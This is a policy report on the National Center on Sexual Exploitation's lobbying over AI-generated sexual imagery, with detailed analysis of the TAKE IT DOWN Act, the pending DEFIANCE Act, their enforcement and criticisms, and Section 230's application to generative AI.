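# The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's federal lobbying on AI-generated sexual imagery

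## Who the National Center on Sexual Exploitation is and how it lobbies Congress

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) is a US non-profit in Washington, DC, that campaigns against pornography, prostitution, sex trafficking and child sexual abuse. In recent years it has also lobbied Congress about sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images or videos of an identifiable person that someone has made or altered with AI or other software. NCOSE counts these as "image-based sexual abuse", its term for making, sharing or threatening to share real or AI-generated sexual images of a person without consent. It wants federal law to force platforms to remove such images, punish the people who publish them, let victims sue, and make platforms and AI companies protect children.

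### Origins, leaders and money

Three New York clergymen founded the group in 1962 as Operation Yorkville, to fight magazines they considered obscene. It became Morality in Media in 1968 and kept that name until 2015. In those decades it framed its work in terms of obscenity and decency. It tried to have the novel *Fanny Hill* banned, supported the Communications Decency Act of 1996 and joined the campaign against same-sex marriage. When it took its current name in 2015, it began to use the language of exploitation and public health. In December 2023 Dawn Hawkins, then chief executive, apologized for past harm to LGBTQ people.

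The group has opposed pornography under all three of its names. In a press statement, NCOSE (2024) described its work as exposing the links between all forms of sexual exploitation, and listed child sexual abuse, prostitution, trafficking and "the public health harms of pornography." If these are all one problem, AI-generated sexual imagery is a new form of it, and the group has an obvious reason to take it up.

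Marcel van der Watt, a former police investigator, is president and chief executive, according to NCOSE's *Meet Our Staff*. Haley McNamara, the executive director, runs campaigns that combine legislation, lawsuits and pressure on companies. Dani Pinter directs the NCOSE Law Center alongside the general counsel, Benjamin Bull, a former prosecutor with a long record in obscenity cases. The center represents survivors in civil suits. NCOSE also leads the Coalition to End Sexual Exploitation, which by its own count has more than 300 member organizations.

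The organization is mid-sized and has grown quickly. Its revenue rose from $1.26 million in the year ending June 2017 to $5.43 million in the year ending June 2024, when it spent $5.44 million, according to tax data in ProPublica's *National Center On Sexual Exploitation Inc*. Contributions made up 99% of the later year's income, but the return reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *National Center on Sexual Exploitation* shows that they included a one-off pandemic tax credit of $837,500, about 15% of revenue. NCOSE had 32 employees. In a report to donors, NCOSE (2025) set out planned budgets of $8 million for 2025–26 and $10 million for 2026–27.

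The public record of NCOSE's lobbying is thin. NCOSE reported $204,000 in lobbying fees for the year to June 2024, just under 4% of its spending. That figure covers payments to outsiders, not the time of NCOSE's own policy staff, and it does not separate federal from state work. Federal law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Web searches turn up no such report in NCOSE's name, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since an outside firm would file under its own name and list NCOSE as a client. VPAP's *National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE)*, a page of Virginia lobbying records, shows a state registration with total expenses of $680 for the 2023 sessions.

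### From pornography to deepfakes

NCOSE presented its views on AI to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 21, 2025, two days after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing sexual images without consent. The written testimony by NCOSE's senior legal counsel, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Christen Price, 2025), discusses pornography first and then software.

Price argued that mainstream pornography is pervasive and violent, and that the four most visited sites have all distributed non-consensual material and profited from it. In Price's account, sexual deepfakes extend this trade. Their makers merge a woman's face with pornographic footage, violating both her and the person whose body appears. AI generators were trained on the same footage, and pornography sites then distribute the deepfakes. Price reported that searches for "deep fake" on XVideos and XNXX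 returned more than 170,000 results in February 2025, and that Pornhub had hosted advertisements and links for deepfake sites.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. A count of search results shows that the sites carry material under that label, but not how many of the videos depict a real person who did not consent. Price's source for the claim about training data is NCOSE's own research. Several of the cases in the testimony could have happened without a pornography site. A high-school junior found that a boy she had never met had made a deepfake from an Instagram photograph and passed it around on Snapchat. In other cases, boys used "nudify" apps, which turn a clothed photograph into a nude one, on pictures of their classmates. Price noted that such apps were easy to get from Apple's and Google's app stores.

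Those school cases fit the other half of Price's argument better. Price told the senators that systemic crimes have "perpetrators and enablers", and that the enablers are established companies that profit from abuse. NCOSE wants to make it "costly for them instead, so that they stop." The reasoning is that a remedy comes too late once an image has spread, because a victim can seldom get it back from everyone who has downloaded it, and that a company that hosts, advertises or sells the tools can prevent more harm than any single prosecution. One can accept this case for deterrence without accepting NCOSE's view of pornography.

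The Law Center applies the same theory in court. In its tax return, NCOSE described recruiting leading plaintiffs' firms to bring dozens and then hundreds of cases, and compared the strategy to the one lawyers used against the tobacco industry. The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a user uploads a sexual deepfake to a social network, the victim may have a claim against the user, but the network can usually get a suit over that content dismissed. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or protect a company from liability for content it creates itself. NCOSE therefore has two reasons to lobby, because new laws can punish individuals and expose companies to regulators and civil suits.

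Price closed by asking Congress to pass three more bills: the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness; the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue; and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care toward minors. Price also objected to a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which was then part of the House budget bill.

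### The methods

NCOSE tends to back bills from the day they are introduced. When senators reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act on May 14, 2025, NCOSE issued a statement the same day commending the Senate. A week later, it issued a similar statement on the DEFIANCE Act, quoting van der Watt on the need for civil remedies as well as criminal penalties.

NCOSE also lobbies through testimony, which it then reuses in appeals to supporters. Three days after the May 21 hearing, *What's Next?* (McNamara, 2025), an email to supporters, quoted Price's figures and linked to a page for writing to Congress about the DEFIANCE Act.

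Joint letters let a sponsor show that a bill has support from both sides. The *S 146 TAKE IT DOWN Act Coalition Support Letter* (2025), dated April 9, urged the House to pass the bill, which the Senate had already passed. Its first signatory was the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national tip line for child abuse material. The supporter list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* is better evidence of NCOSE's own place in that alliance, because it names NCOSE second, after NCMEC. The list also includes the National Decency Coalition, the liberal Center for American Progress, the consumer group Public Citizen and the National Organization for Women.

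NCOSE writes form letters for supporters to send to Congress under their own names. *Stand with Survivors of Deepfake Pornography*, posted after the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, has a message for constituents that asks their House member to cosponsor the bill, which it cites by number. An earlier page from late 2025, *Urge Congress to Support the AI LEAD Act & the GUARD Act!*, did the same for two Senate bills on AI products and chatbots. The letters take little effort to send. An office that receives them can tell that constituents care about a bill, but not how many would have written unprompted.

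On September 1, 2026, the Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA), NCOSE and the anti-sexual-violence network RAINN brought 18 advocates and victims to the Capitol to press for the DEFIANCE Act. The group met with more than 15 congressional offices, according to SVPA's *Survivors urge the House to Pass the DEFIANCE Act at Advocacy Day* (2026). SVPA says it wrote the bill with members of Congress and survivors, so NCOSE is a partner in the campaign rather than its originator.

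NCOSE also lobbies the executive branch. In November 2025, it told supporters in *White House Briefing and Recent Public Policy Wins* that it had briefed the National Security Council and other senior officials on sextortion, the use of sexual images for blackmail.

### Where the numbers come from

NCOSE's statements rely on a few statistics, some of which are hard to trace. In December 2024, Hawkins said that "one in five Americans" had found their explicit images shared without consent, but named no study. Five months later, NCOSE's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!* cited a 2017 survey in which 1 in 8 people had experienced either the distribution of such images or a threat of it. The 2017 figure is lower even though it also counts threats. A later survey or a different definition might explain the gap, but readers can't check without knowing the sample and question behind the one-in-five figure.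 The 2017 survey predates current AI tools, so although it supports the claim that image-based abuse was already common, it doesn't measure how common deepfakes are.

In the same article, NCOSE wrote that 51% of survivors contemplate suicide, again without citing a source. Such a figure depends on how researchers found the survivors. A survey that recruits through a helpline or a campaign website will reach people in more distress than a random sample would. The figure is a reason to take the risk of suicide seriously, but the article gives no evidence that it is the rate for all victims.

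Price gave the subcommittee the best-known figures, that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography are women. Price footnoted both to a 2023 infographic by Home Security Heroes, a security website. McNamara's email then shortened the second figure to 99% of "those who are targeted", without limiting it to pornography. Price also gave older figures from a Harvard master's thesis by Victoria Rousay, which repeats one company's count. Between 2018 and 2020, malicious and pornographic deepfakes together made up 93% of the videos, and 90% of deepfake pornography mainly targeted women. The categories differ slightly, but both sets of figures indicate that most deepfake videos then online were sexual and that nearly all of the sexual ones showed women.

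NCOSE sometimes concludes more from these figures than they support. Each is a share of videos or of targets, not a number of victims. A count of videos on public websites also misses the still images that classmates send each other. The 98% figure is three years old, and it can fall even while the number of sexual deepfakes rises, if other kinds grow faster.

Two other figures measure the problem more directly. Price noted that NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, though part of that rise may come from companies looking harder. The child-safety group Thorn found in 2025 that 13% of young people personally knew someone who had been the target of a sexual deepfake while under 18. Many respondents can know the same victim, so 13% is not the share of young people who have been targeted.

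Price's evidence on pornography itself is weaker. The testimony compares US survey data, in which the share of men using pornography rose from 26% in the 1970s to 34% in the 2000s, with newer studies that found rates of regular use between 84% and 94%. Judging by their titles, the newer studies covered Korean men, young Australians and American fraternity members. Comparing these groups with American men in general cannot show a trend.

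### The dispute over motives

Critics say NCOSE's real target is lawful adult material and that it uses the issue of abuse to pursue that goal. The Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset Section 230 Act*, a bill summary from the adult industry's trade association, lists NCOSE among "pro-censorship groups" and includes its old name, Morality in Media. The industry has a financial stake, but critics outside it have raised similar objections. After NCOSE campaigned in 2017 against a research database used in schools, James LaRue of the American Library Association accused the group of trying to impose its standards on other families by suppressing content. Elizabeth Nolan Brown of the libertarian magazine *Reason* has argued that NCOSE repackaged an older sexual morality as protection from trauma.

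NCOSE replies that it is "firmly committed to a nonpartisan, nonreligious approach" because the harms of exploitation cross political and religious lines. This answers the charge about religion but not the one about lawful pornography, on which NCOSE's own words mostly support its critics. In its 2025 report to donors, it celebrated that the foundation of the pornography industry "is cracking". NCOSE would reject the word "censorship" because it believes that the industry rests on exploitation and that the line between lawful and abusive material is much less clear than its opponents claim.

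Suspicion about NCOSE's motives does not determine whether a particular bill is sound. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against online censorship, also backs the DEFIANCE Act. Its appeal, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, argues that the bill is specific enough to leave other speech alone. The suspicion matters more when the text of a bill could cover consensual material.

### How bills pass, and when they die

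Three rules of Congress affect what NCOSE can win. One is unanimous consent, which the Senate often uses to pass bills. A senator asks the chamber to approve a bill without a roll-call vote, and it passes if nobody objects. When a bill "passed unanimously" in this way, it means that no senator objected, which is weaker evidence of support than a hundred recorded votes in favor.

The House has its own fast route, called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, prohibits floor amendments and requires support from two-thirds of the members voting. Broadly popular bills easily reach that threshold. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed 409 to 2, well above the 274 votes it needed. But the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor, so a bill with plenty of votes can still wait indefinitely.

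The last rule is that a bill lapses if it has not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year Congress, which for the present one is January 3, 2027. Even a bill that has already passed the Senate must then be introduced again. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate in January 2026 and then stalled in the House, as CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported in November. On November 17, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, NCOSE urged Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

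## Removing images and prosecuting those who publish them: the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act lapsed once in this way before President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has enforced the removal requirement since May 19, 2026.

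### The crimes

The Act uses a 2022 law's definition of an intimate image, which covers nudity and sexual acts. A "digital forgery" is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The Act therefore does not cover drawings or obvious collages.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term |
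|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image of an adult | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy; the person had not voluntarily exposed the content in public or commercially; it is not a matter of public concern; the publisher intended harm or caused it | 2 years |
| Publishing a forgery of an adult | The person did not consent to publication; the conditions on exposure, public concern and harm also apply | 2 years |
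| Publishing a real image or a forgery of a minor | The publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | The person made the threat intentionally, to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress | 2 years (adult), 3 years (minor) |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | Same as for a real image | 18 months (adult), 30 months (minor) |

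In every publication case, prosecutors must also show that the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish the image. Harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. Agreeing to pose for a picture, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication. Courts can impose fines and must order restitution to the victim.

The Act exempts police work, medical uses and good-faith reports of abuse. It also excludes child pornography and obscene depictions of child abuse, which other criminal laws cover. Another exemption covers people who publish images of themselves. Read literally, it could protect a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner, though a court might reject that reading.

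### The removal duty

A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for users' content or regularly publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. Social networks qualify, and the FTC's guide for businesses also lists messaging, image-sharing, video-sharing and gaming platforms. The Act exempts internet access providers, email, and sites that mainly offer material they have chosen, such as a film service with a comment section. That last exemption does not apply to a site whose business includes non-consensual intimate images.

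A valid request must come in writing from the person in the image or someone authorized to act for them. It needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that it was published without their consent. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

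A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, based on facts that make it apparent the image was published unlawfully, even if the image turns out to be lawful. If a platform does not reasonably comply with the Act, the FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

### Forty-eight hours in practice

If a 19-year-old student finds an AI-made nude of herself on a social network at 8 p.m. on a Monday, the network's 48-hour deadline to remove it starts only when the network receives a valid request, however long the image has been up.

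At 9 p.m. she submits the network's removal form. She gives a link to the post, her electronic signature, an email address and a sentence explaining that she never agreed to the publication. She does not need an account. According to the FTC's guide, the network should give her a tracking number so that she, the network and the police can all refer to the same image. The network now has until 9 p.m. on Wednesday to remove it.

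While she waits, she can open a case at StopNCII.org, a free tool that the FTC recommends to victims. It makes a digital fingerprint of the picture and sends only the fingerprint to platforms that have volunteered to participate. Those platforms can then block matching uploads. If she were 16, she would use a similar service from NCMEC, also named Take It Down.

On Tuesday afternoon, 18 hours after her request, a classmate reposts the picture on the same network and on another site. The network must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies by the Wednesday deadline, so she does not have to report the new copy there. The other site does not have to act until she sends it a separate request, and it then has 48 hours. A cropped or recolored version may not count as "identical", so she may have to report that too.

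If the original is still up after 9 p.m. on Wednesday, she can complain to the FTC at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where each report can cover up to five images. The Act sets no deadline for the FTC to respond and does not let her sue the network or the classmate. She can go to the police at any point, but prosecutors would have to identify who posted the picture and prove the elements of the crime.

### What the law does not reach

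The Act does not criminalize making a sexual deepfake and keeping it private. A college student who runs a classmate's photograph through a "nudify" app breaks this law only by publishing the resulting image, or by threatening to publish it in order to frighten or extort the classmate.

The Act may not cover private sharing. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which gives Congress nonpartisan legal analysis, pointed out the day after the signing that the Act does not define "publish". If the word means making something public, sending a deepfake to one person by direct message may not be a crime. One federal court has read publishing more broadly, in a case about Twitter's direct messages under a different provision. But judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The question matters in schools, where pupils often share images by phone.

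The Act protects only people whom a viewer can recognize by a face, a likeness or another feature such as a birthmark. In its 2025 testimony, NCOSE counted the performer whose body appears in a deepfake as a second victim. The Act does not protect that performer unless they are recognizable too.

Whether a stand-alone image generator is a covered platform depends on how it works. If it returns each picture privately to the user who asked for it, it is not obviously a forum for users' content. If it adds a public gallery, it looks more like one. A nudify service might qualify even without a gallery, because it arguably "makes available" non-consensual images regularly. That argument is much weaker for a general-purpose generator that seldom produces them.

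The FTC takes a broad view of which companies the Act covers. On May 20, 2026, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The letter template (FTC, 2026) states that staff have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform, but that this is not a formal determination. It does not specify which part of the definition applies. Even if the FTC is right, the Act would only require these companies to take down particular images on request. It does not prohibit the tools, and a victim who doesn't know that an image exists cannot ask for its removal.

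A drafting problem could weaken the removal duty. The criminal part of the Act treats "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. CRS noted that a court might conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes. The FTC reads the duty as covering both, which is probably the better reading because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

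### NCOSE's campaign for the Act

The bill grew out of a school case. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) recounts that in October 2023, classmates used nudify tools on photographs from two high-school students' social media profiles. At a hearing the following June, the students' families asked Congress to act. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill on June 18, 2024, and NCOSE endorsed it the same day in a statement headlined *“Take it Down Act” is a “Lifeline” for Victims of Deepfake Pornography* (2024).

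The Senate passed that version unanimously, but it lapsed at the end of the Congress. When Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced it, NCOSE's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Reintroduced in Senate* (2025) argued that victims found it "nearly impossible" to get images removed, a point the group repeated until the House voted. The Senate passed the bill again on February 13, 2025. In April, after a House committee had approved it, NCOSE pressed for a floor vote in *U.S. House Must Pass TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), citing more than 120 endorsers, including Snap and Roblox.

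The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28. In NCOSE's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House, Heads to President’s Desk* (2025), the group's policy director, Eleanor Gaetan, thanked First Lady Melania Trump and the two senators. Three weeks later, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Signed Into Law* (2025), NCOSE's president, van der Watt, said the law had "passed unusually fast" and credited the first lady and support from both parties. NCOSE used the same statement to promote its own report on pornography sites.

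It is hard to judge how much NCOSE contributed. Meta, Google, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Fraternal Order of Police also endorsed the bill, and the House vote was so lopsided that passage did not depend on any one group winning votes. If outside pressure mattered, it probably mattered earlier, when House leaders were deciding whether to schedule the bill. They had the first lady's support to consider as well as the coalition's letters.

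NCOSE's summaries of the Act are less precise than its text. In April and May 2025, NCOSE wrote that the Act "criminalizes the act of uploading image-based sexual abuse". NCOSE's definition of that abuse includes "sexualized" images, while the Act covers only nudity and sexual acts. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini might therefore meet NCOSE's definition but fall outside the Act. The summaries also omit the Act's conditions on intent, harm and public concern.

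NCOSE's later article *Victory! Senate Passes DEFIANCE Act to Combat Sexual Deepfakes*, from January 2026, has plainer errors. It says the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes "possessing and distributing" AI-generated abuse a federal crime, but the Act creates no possession offense. The word "possesses" appears in it only in the exemption for people with images of themselves. The article also says the 48-hour removal period begins when "a user" flags an image, whereas the Act requires a signed request from the person depicted or their representative.

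The possession error matters because banning possession would raise a separate constitutional question. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects having AI-generated child abuse images at home if they show no real child (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). A deepfake shows a real person, so the ruling does not settle whether Congress could ban possessing one, but it suggests that such a ban would face a serious challenge.

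### The objections

Critics object mainly to the removal duty. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against non-consensual pornography, and CRS found that the Act's criminal provisions share important features with those laws, such as a focus on identifiable people and demanding standards of intent. The state laws offer much less guidance on how courts would treat a 48-hour removal rule. If a court struck that rule down, the criminal provisions would remain in force, because the Act makes its parts severable.

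The main worry is that platforms will remove lawful images. Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has warned that people will misuse the short deadline. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an online civil-liberties group, said in CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* that if a platform asks its lawyer whether a doubtful post is worth a $53,000 penalty, the lawyer will always say to take it down.

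A simple calculation supports Branum. Suppose a platform thinks a request has a 5% chance of being justified and expects the full penalty for ignoring a justified request. Keeping the post has an expected cost of about $2,650, far more than most single posts are worth to a platform, while removing it costs almost nothing. The real risk is lower because the FTC will not pursue every refusal and the Act requires only reasonable compliance, but platforms still have an incentive to remove the post.

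Supporters reply that delay does more damage than a mistaken removal. An image can spread too widely to recall in two days, and van der Watt argued for the bill on the grounds that victims had no dependable way to get one taken down. That is a good reason for a short deadline when the image is a nude of a private person who denies consent, but it is less persuasive when the facts are in dispute. *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, gives the examples of a person who later withdraws consent and an image with news or satirical value. The firm also finds it unclear whether a completed form is enough to make a request "valid" or whether the image must actually be non-consensual.

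The person who posted the image has little recourse under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has no equivalent of copyright law's counter-notice, a formal reply that can get removed material restored. CRS cites both EFF and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) for the argument that the removal rules are too broad. CCRI's criticism carries particular weight because the group campaigns for victims of this abuse. Supporters can answer that a counter-notice would let an abuser put the image back up and force the victim to argue with him. But a platform could hear an appeal while keeping the image offline, which the Act neither requires nor forbids. The Act also doesn't require platforms to publish figures on requests and mistakes, which would show how common wrongful removals are.

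The Act exempts email but not private messages, and the FTC counts messaging services among covered platforms. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot search for copies of an image. Critics fear that the duty to remove copies will push companies to weaken encryption or scan messages on users' phones. Supporters can point to the words "reasonable efforts" and "known" copies, which give an encrypted service a fair argument that it need not search messages it cannot read. The FTC's guide does not mention encryption, so companies have to rely on their own reading of the Act.

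Branum also doubts that the FTC can apply the law fairly, because it is now "in the business of regulating content moderation" and would need resources on the scale of a large social media company's. If the agency can't pursue every complaint, it could go easy on favored companies or single out disfavored ones. The FTC does have some experience with the subject. In 2018 it sued a website operator, Emp Media, over the disclosure of intimate images without consent. In May 2026 it sent the same reminder to 15 large companies, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and X, where users had prompted the chatbot Grok for sexual deepfakes a few months earlier. Sending a reminder takes little effort, however, so the agency's choice of whom to sue will be a better test of its fairness.

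### Enforcement so far

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty on April 7, 2026. Strahler harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and sent one victim's co-workers fake videos of her having sex with her father. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos and posted them online.

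In September a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison. That sentence is a poor measure of the Act's own effect, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse. The Act's maximum sentence for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years, and only about the last month of the harassment came after it took effect. Still, Ohio had no law aimed specifically at deepfakes, Cole noted, so the Act let prosecutors charge conduct that state law did not name.

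Prosecutors have also pursued publishers on a larger scale. In June 2026 the Justice Department brought a criminal action involving websites that allegedly published AI-generated nudes of famous women, and seized their domain names, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Such cases may remain rare. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that they are increasingly difficult to prosecute.

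The FTC has so far used publicity and warnings against platforms. It opened its complaint site on May 19, 2026 (FTC, 2026), the day the removal duty took effect. The next day it told the 12 nudify companies to contact it within 48 hours with a plan to comply. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for victims whose removal requests had failed. It does not appear to have brought a case against a platform under the Act by early December 2026.

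When the FTC enforces the removal duty against a platform, the platform may invoke the liability shield of Section 230. The Act does not address how the two laws fit together. CRS suggested that the FTC might argue in response that the Act implicitly repeals the shield for violations of the removal duty, and that a court might then have to decide whether the two laws can be reconciled.

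## Suing the makers and the companies: the DEFIANCE Act and Section 230

The TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on prosecutors and the FTC for enforcement, so if neither pursues a victim's case, all she can do under the law is request removal. The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837 in the Senate, H.R. 3562 in the House) would let her sue the person responsible. Whether she could also sue the company whose AI model made the picture depends largely on Section 230, which NCOSE wants Congress to repeal.

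### What the DEFIANCE Act would allow

Since 2022, federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses a real intimate image of them without consent. The Senate-passed text of the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would extend that right to digital forgeries, which it defines much as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. A forgery would be covered even if a label said it was fake.

| What the defendant did | What the victim must prove |
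|---|---|
| Disclosed a real intimate image | She did not consent to the disclosure, and the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it |
| Disclosed a forgery, made or kept one intending to disclose it, or asked for one and received it | She did not consent, and the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it |
| Made a forgery, with or without a plan to disclose it | As above, and the defendant also knew or recklessly disregarded that making it harmed her or was reasonably likely to |

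The claim for simply making a forgery would cover people who make a deepfake and keep it private, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not prohibit. It is also likely to be the hardest claim to win. The bill's findings describe harm from forgeries that people disclose, obtain or make with intent to disclose, but not from forgeries that their makers keep private. A defendant could argue that an image nobody else saw was not likely to hurt anyone.

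A winning plaintiff could choose a fixed sum without having to prove her losses: $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Alternatively, she could claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. That option suits a case against a commercial deepfake site, because she would need to prove only the site's gross revenue, and the site would have to prove its expenses. The court could also award legal fees and punitive damages, and order the defendant to delete the image.

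A victim would have ten years to sue, counted from when she discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later. A girl who finds a deepfake of herself at 14 could therefore sue until she is 28. The bill also lets judges allow pseudonyms, seal documents and keep the images in the court's custody. Judges can already do some of this. In July 2026, a California judge let women suing xAI over AI deepfakes remain anonymous (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). But xAI contested their anonymity, and an explicit rule would shorten such disputes.

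NCOSE's summaries again overstate what the bill covers. In January 2026 NCOSE wrote that anyone who generates or distributes such images without consent "can be found liable", leaving out what the bill requires the defendant to have known. In an earlier email, NCOSE told supporters that the bill's ban on possession with intent to distribute "includes sextortion". The ban does cover some blackmail with forgeries, but if the blackmailer holds a real photograph, the victim has no claim under the bill until the blackmailer discloses it.

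### From complaint to award

Suppose the bill is law and the 19-year-old student from the earlier example wants to sue whoever posted the AI-made nude of her. She knows only the name of an anonymous account. Her lawyer files a complaint in federal court against "John Doe", asks the judge to let her proceed as "Jane Doe", and gets permission to subpoena the social network for the account's email and internet addresses. Another subpoena, to an internet provider, produces the name of a 20-year-old classmate.

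She now has to show that he knowingly made or posted the picture and at least recklessly disregarded her lack of consent. His messages joking to friends about how angry she would be are good evidence. She has to prove her case to the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, and she doesn't have to prove that he meant to harm her by posting the picture.

Her therapy and lost wages come to $15,000, so she chooses the fixed sum. That sum is $250,000 because the classmate had been harassing her for months. With $60,000 in legal fees, the judgment is for $310,000.

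The award would be hard to collect. The classmate has no savings and takes home $30,000 a year. Federal law generally limits wage garnishment for ordinary debts to a quarter of take-home pay, or $7,500 a year here, so full payment would take more than 41 years even without interest. A lawyer working for a share of the award would make this calculation before taking the case. The plaintiff may value the order to delete the picture more than the money.

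If the subpoenas had led only to a throwaway email address and a service that hides users' locations, she would have had nobody to serve with the complaint, and the court would eventually have dismissed it. According to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to work out who made an image. When the House version of an earlier bill was introduced, Dawn Hawkins of NCOSE predicted in a release from Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office that the law would "surely stop many abusers". Such a law could deter people who are easy to identify and have something to lose, which describes many classmates, former partners and commercial sites but not careful anonymous users.

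### Two Senate votes and no House vote

In June 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected on the Senate floor to an earlier version of the bill, which SVPA says it co-wrote. She said it was too broad and could bring a flood of lawsuits against platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a tracker of members' positions. The Senate passed that version, U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), the following month. In December a coalition letter from Encode (2024), a youth-led AI policy group, asked the House to act in the lame-duck session. The House did not, and the bill lapsed.

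The Senate passed the current version of the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026. BillTrack50 lists its last step as "held at the desk", meaning the House has received the bill but not sent it to a committee. House leaders could bring it to the floor at any time. A week after the Senate vote, SVPA reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had publicly expressed support for the bill. NCOSE asked for a lame-duck vote on November 17, as Encode's coalition had two years earlier.

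The most often reported explanation for the delay is political. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that House Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny its Democratic sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a success before a possible presidential run in 2028. *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026) reported that Ocasio-Cortez gave much the same account a week later. Neither account settles the matter, because the first relies on unnamed sources and Ocasio-Cortez has the most reason to believe the second. Passing the bill would also be a success for its lead House Republican, Laurel Lee of Florida.

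Free-speech objections to the DEFIANCE Act have been milder than those to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed the 2024 version of the DEFIANCE Act because it would have little effect on valuable speech, although the center's Becca Branum had criticized the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule. OpenAI called the present bill smart legislation in November, Semblen notes. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a person who sues has to persuade a court before anyone must delete anything, whereas a removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act takes effect within 48 hours. The bill also keeps the 2022 law's exception for matters of public concern. Political satire that looks real is the difficult case. Its maker could not rely on a label and would have to argue, possibly in an expensive lawsuit, that the public-concern exception or the First Amendment protects it.

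The bill does not override Section 230. As long as that law remains in force, a network that only hosts a user's deepfake would keep its usual defense, which answers Lummis's objection.

### Who creates a generated image

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". That clearly covers a deepfake a user makes elsewhere and uploads. Judge John Mendez relied on Section 230 when he sided with Elon Musk's social network X against a California law on election deepfakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X had not made the videos at issue.

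Section 230's wording fits less well when an image comes from a company's own model. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information, so a user and a company can both qualify. When someone uploads a clothed photograph and types "remove her clothes," the model adds the nudity, which is the part that makes the image unlawful. The company can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and that its model only carried out the request, as photo-editing software does. That argument seems weaker, and Section 230's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, both said in 2023 that it does not protect generative AI.

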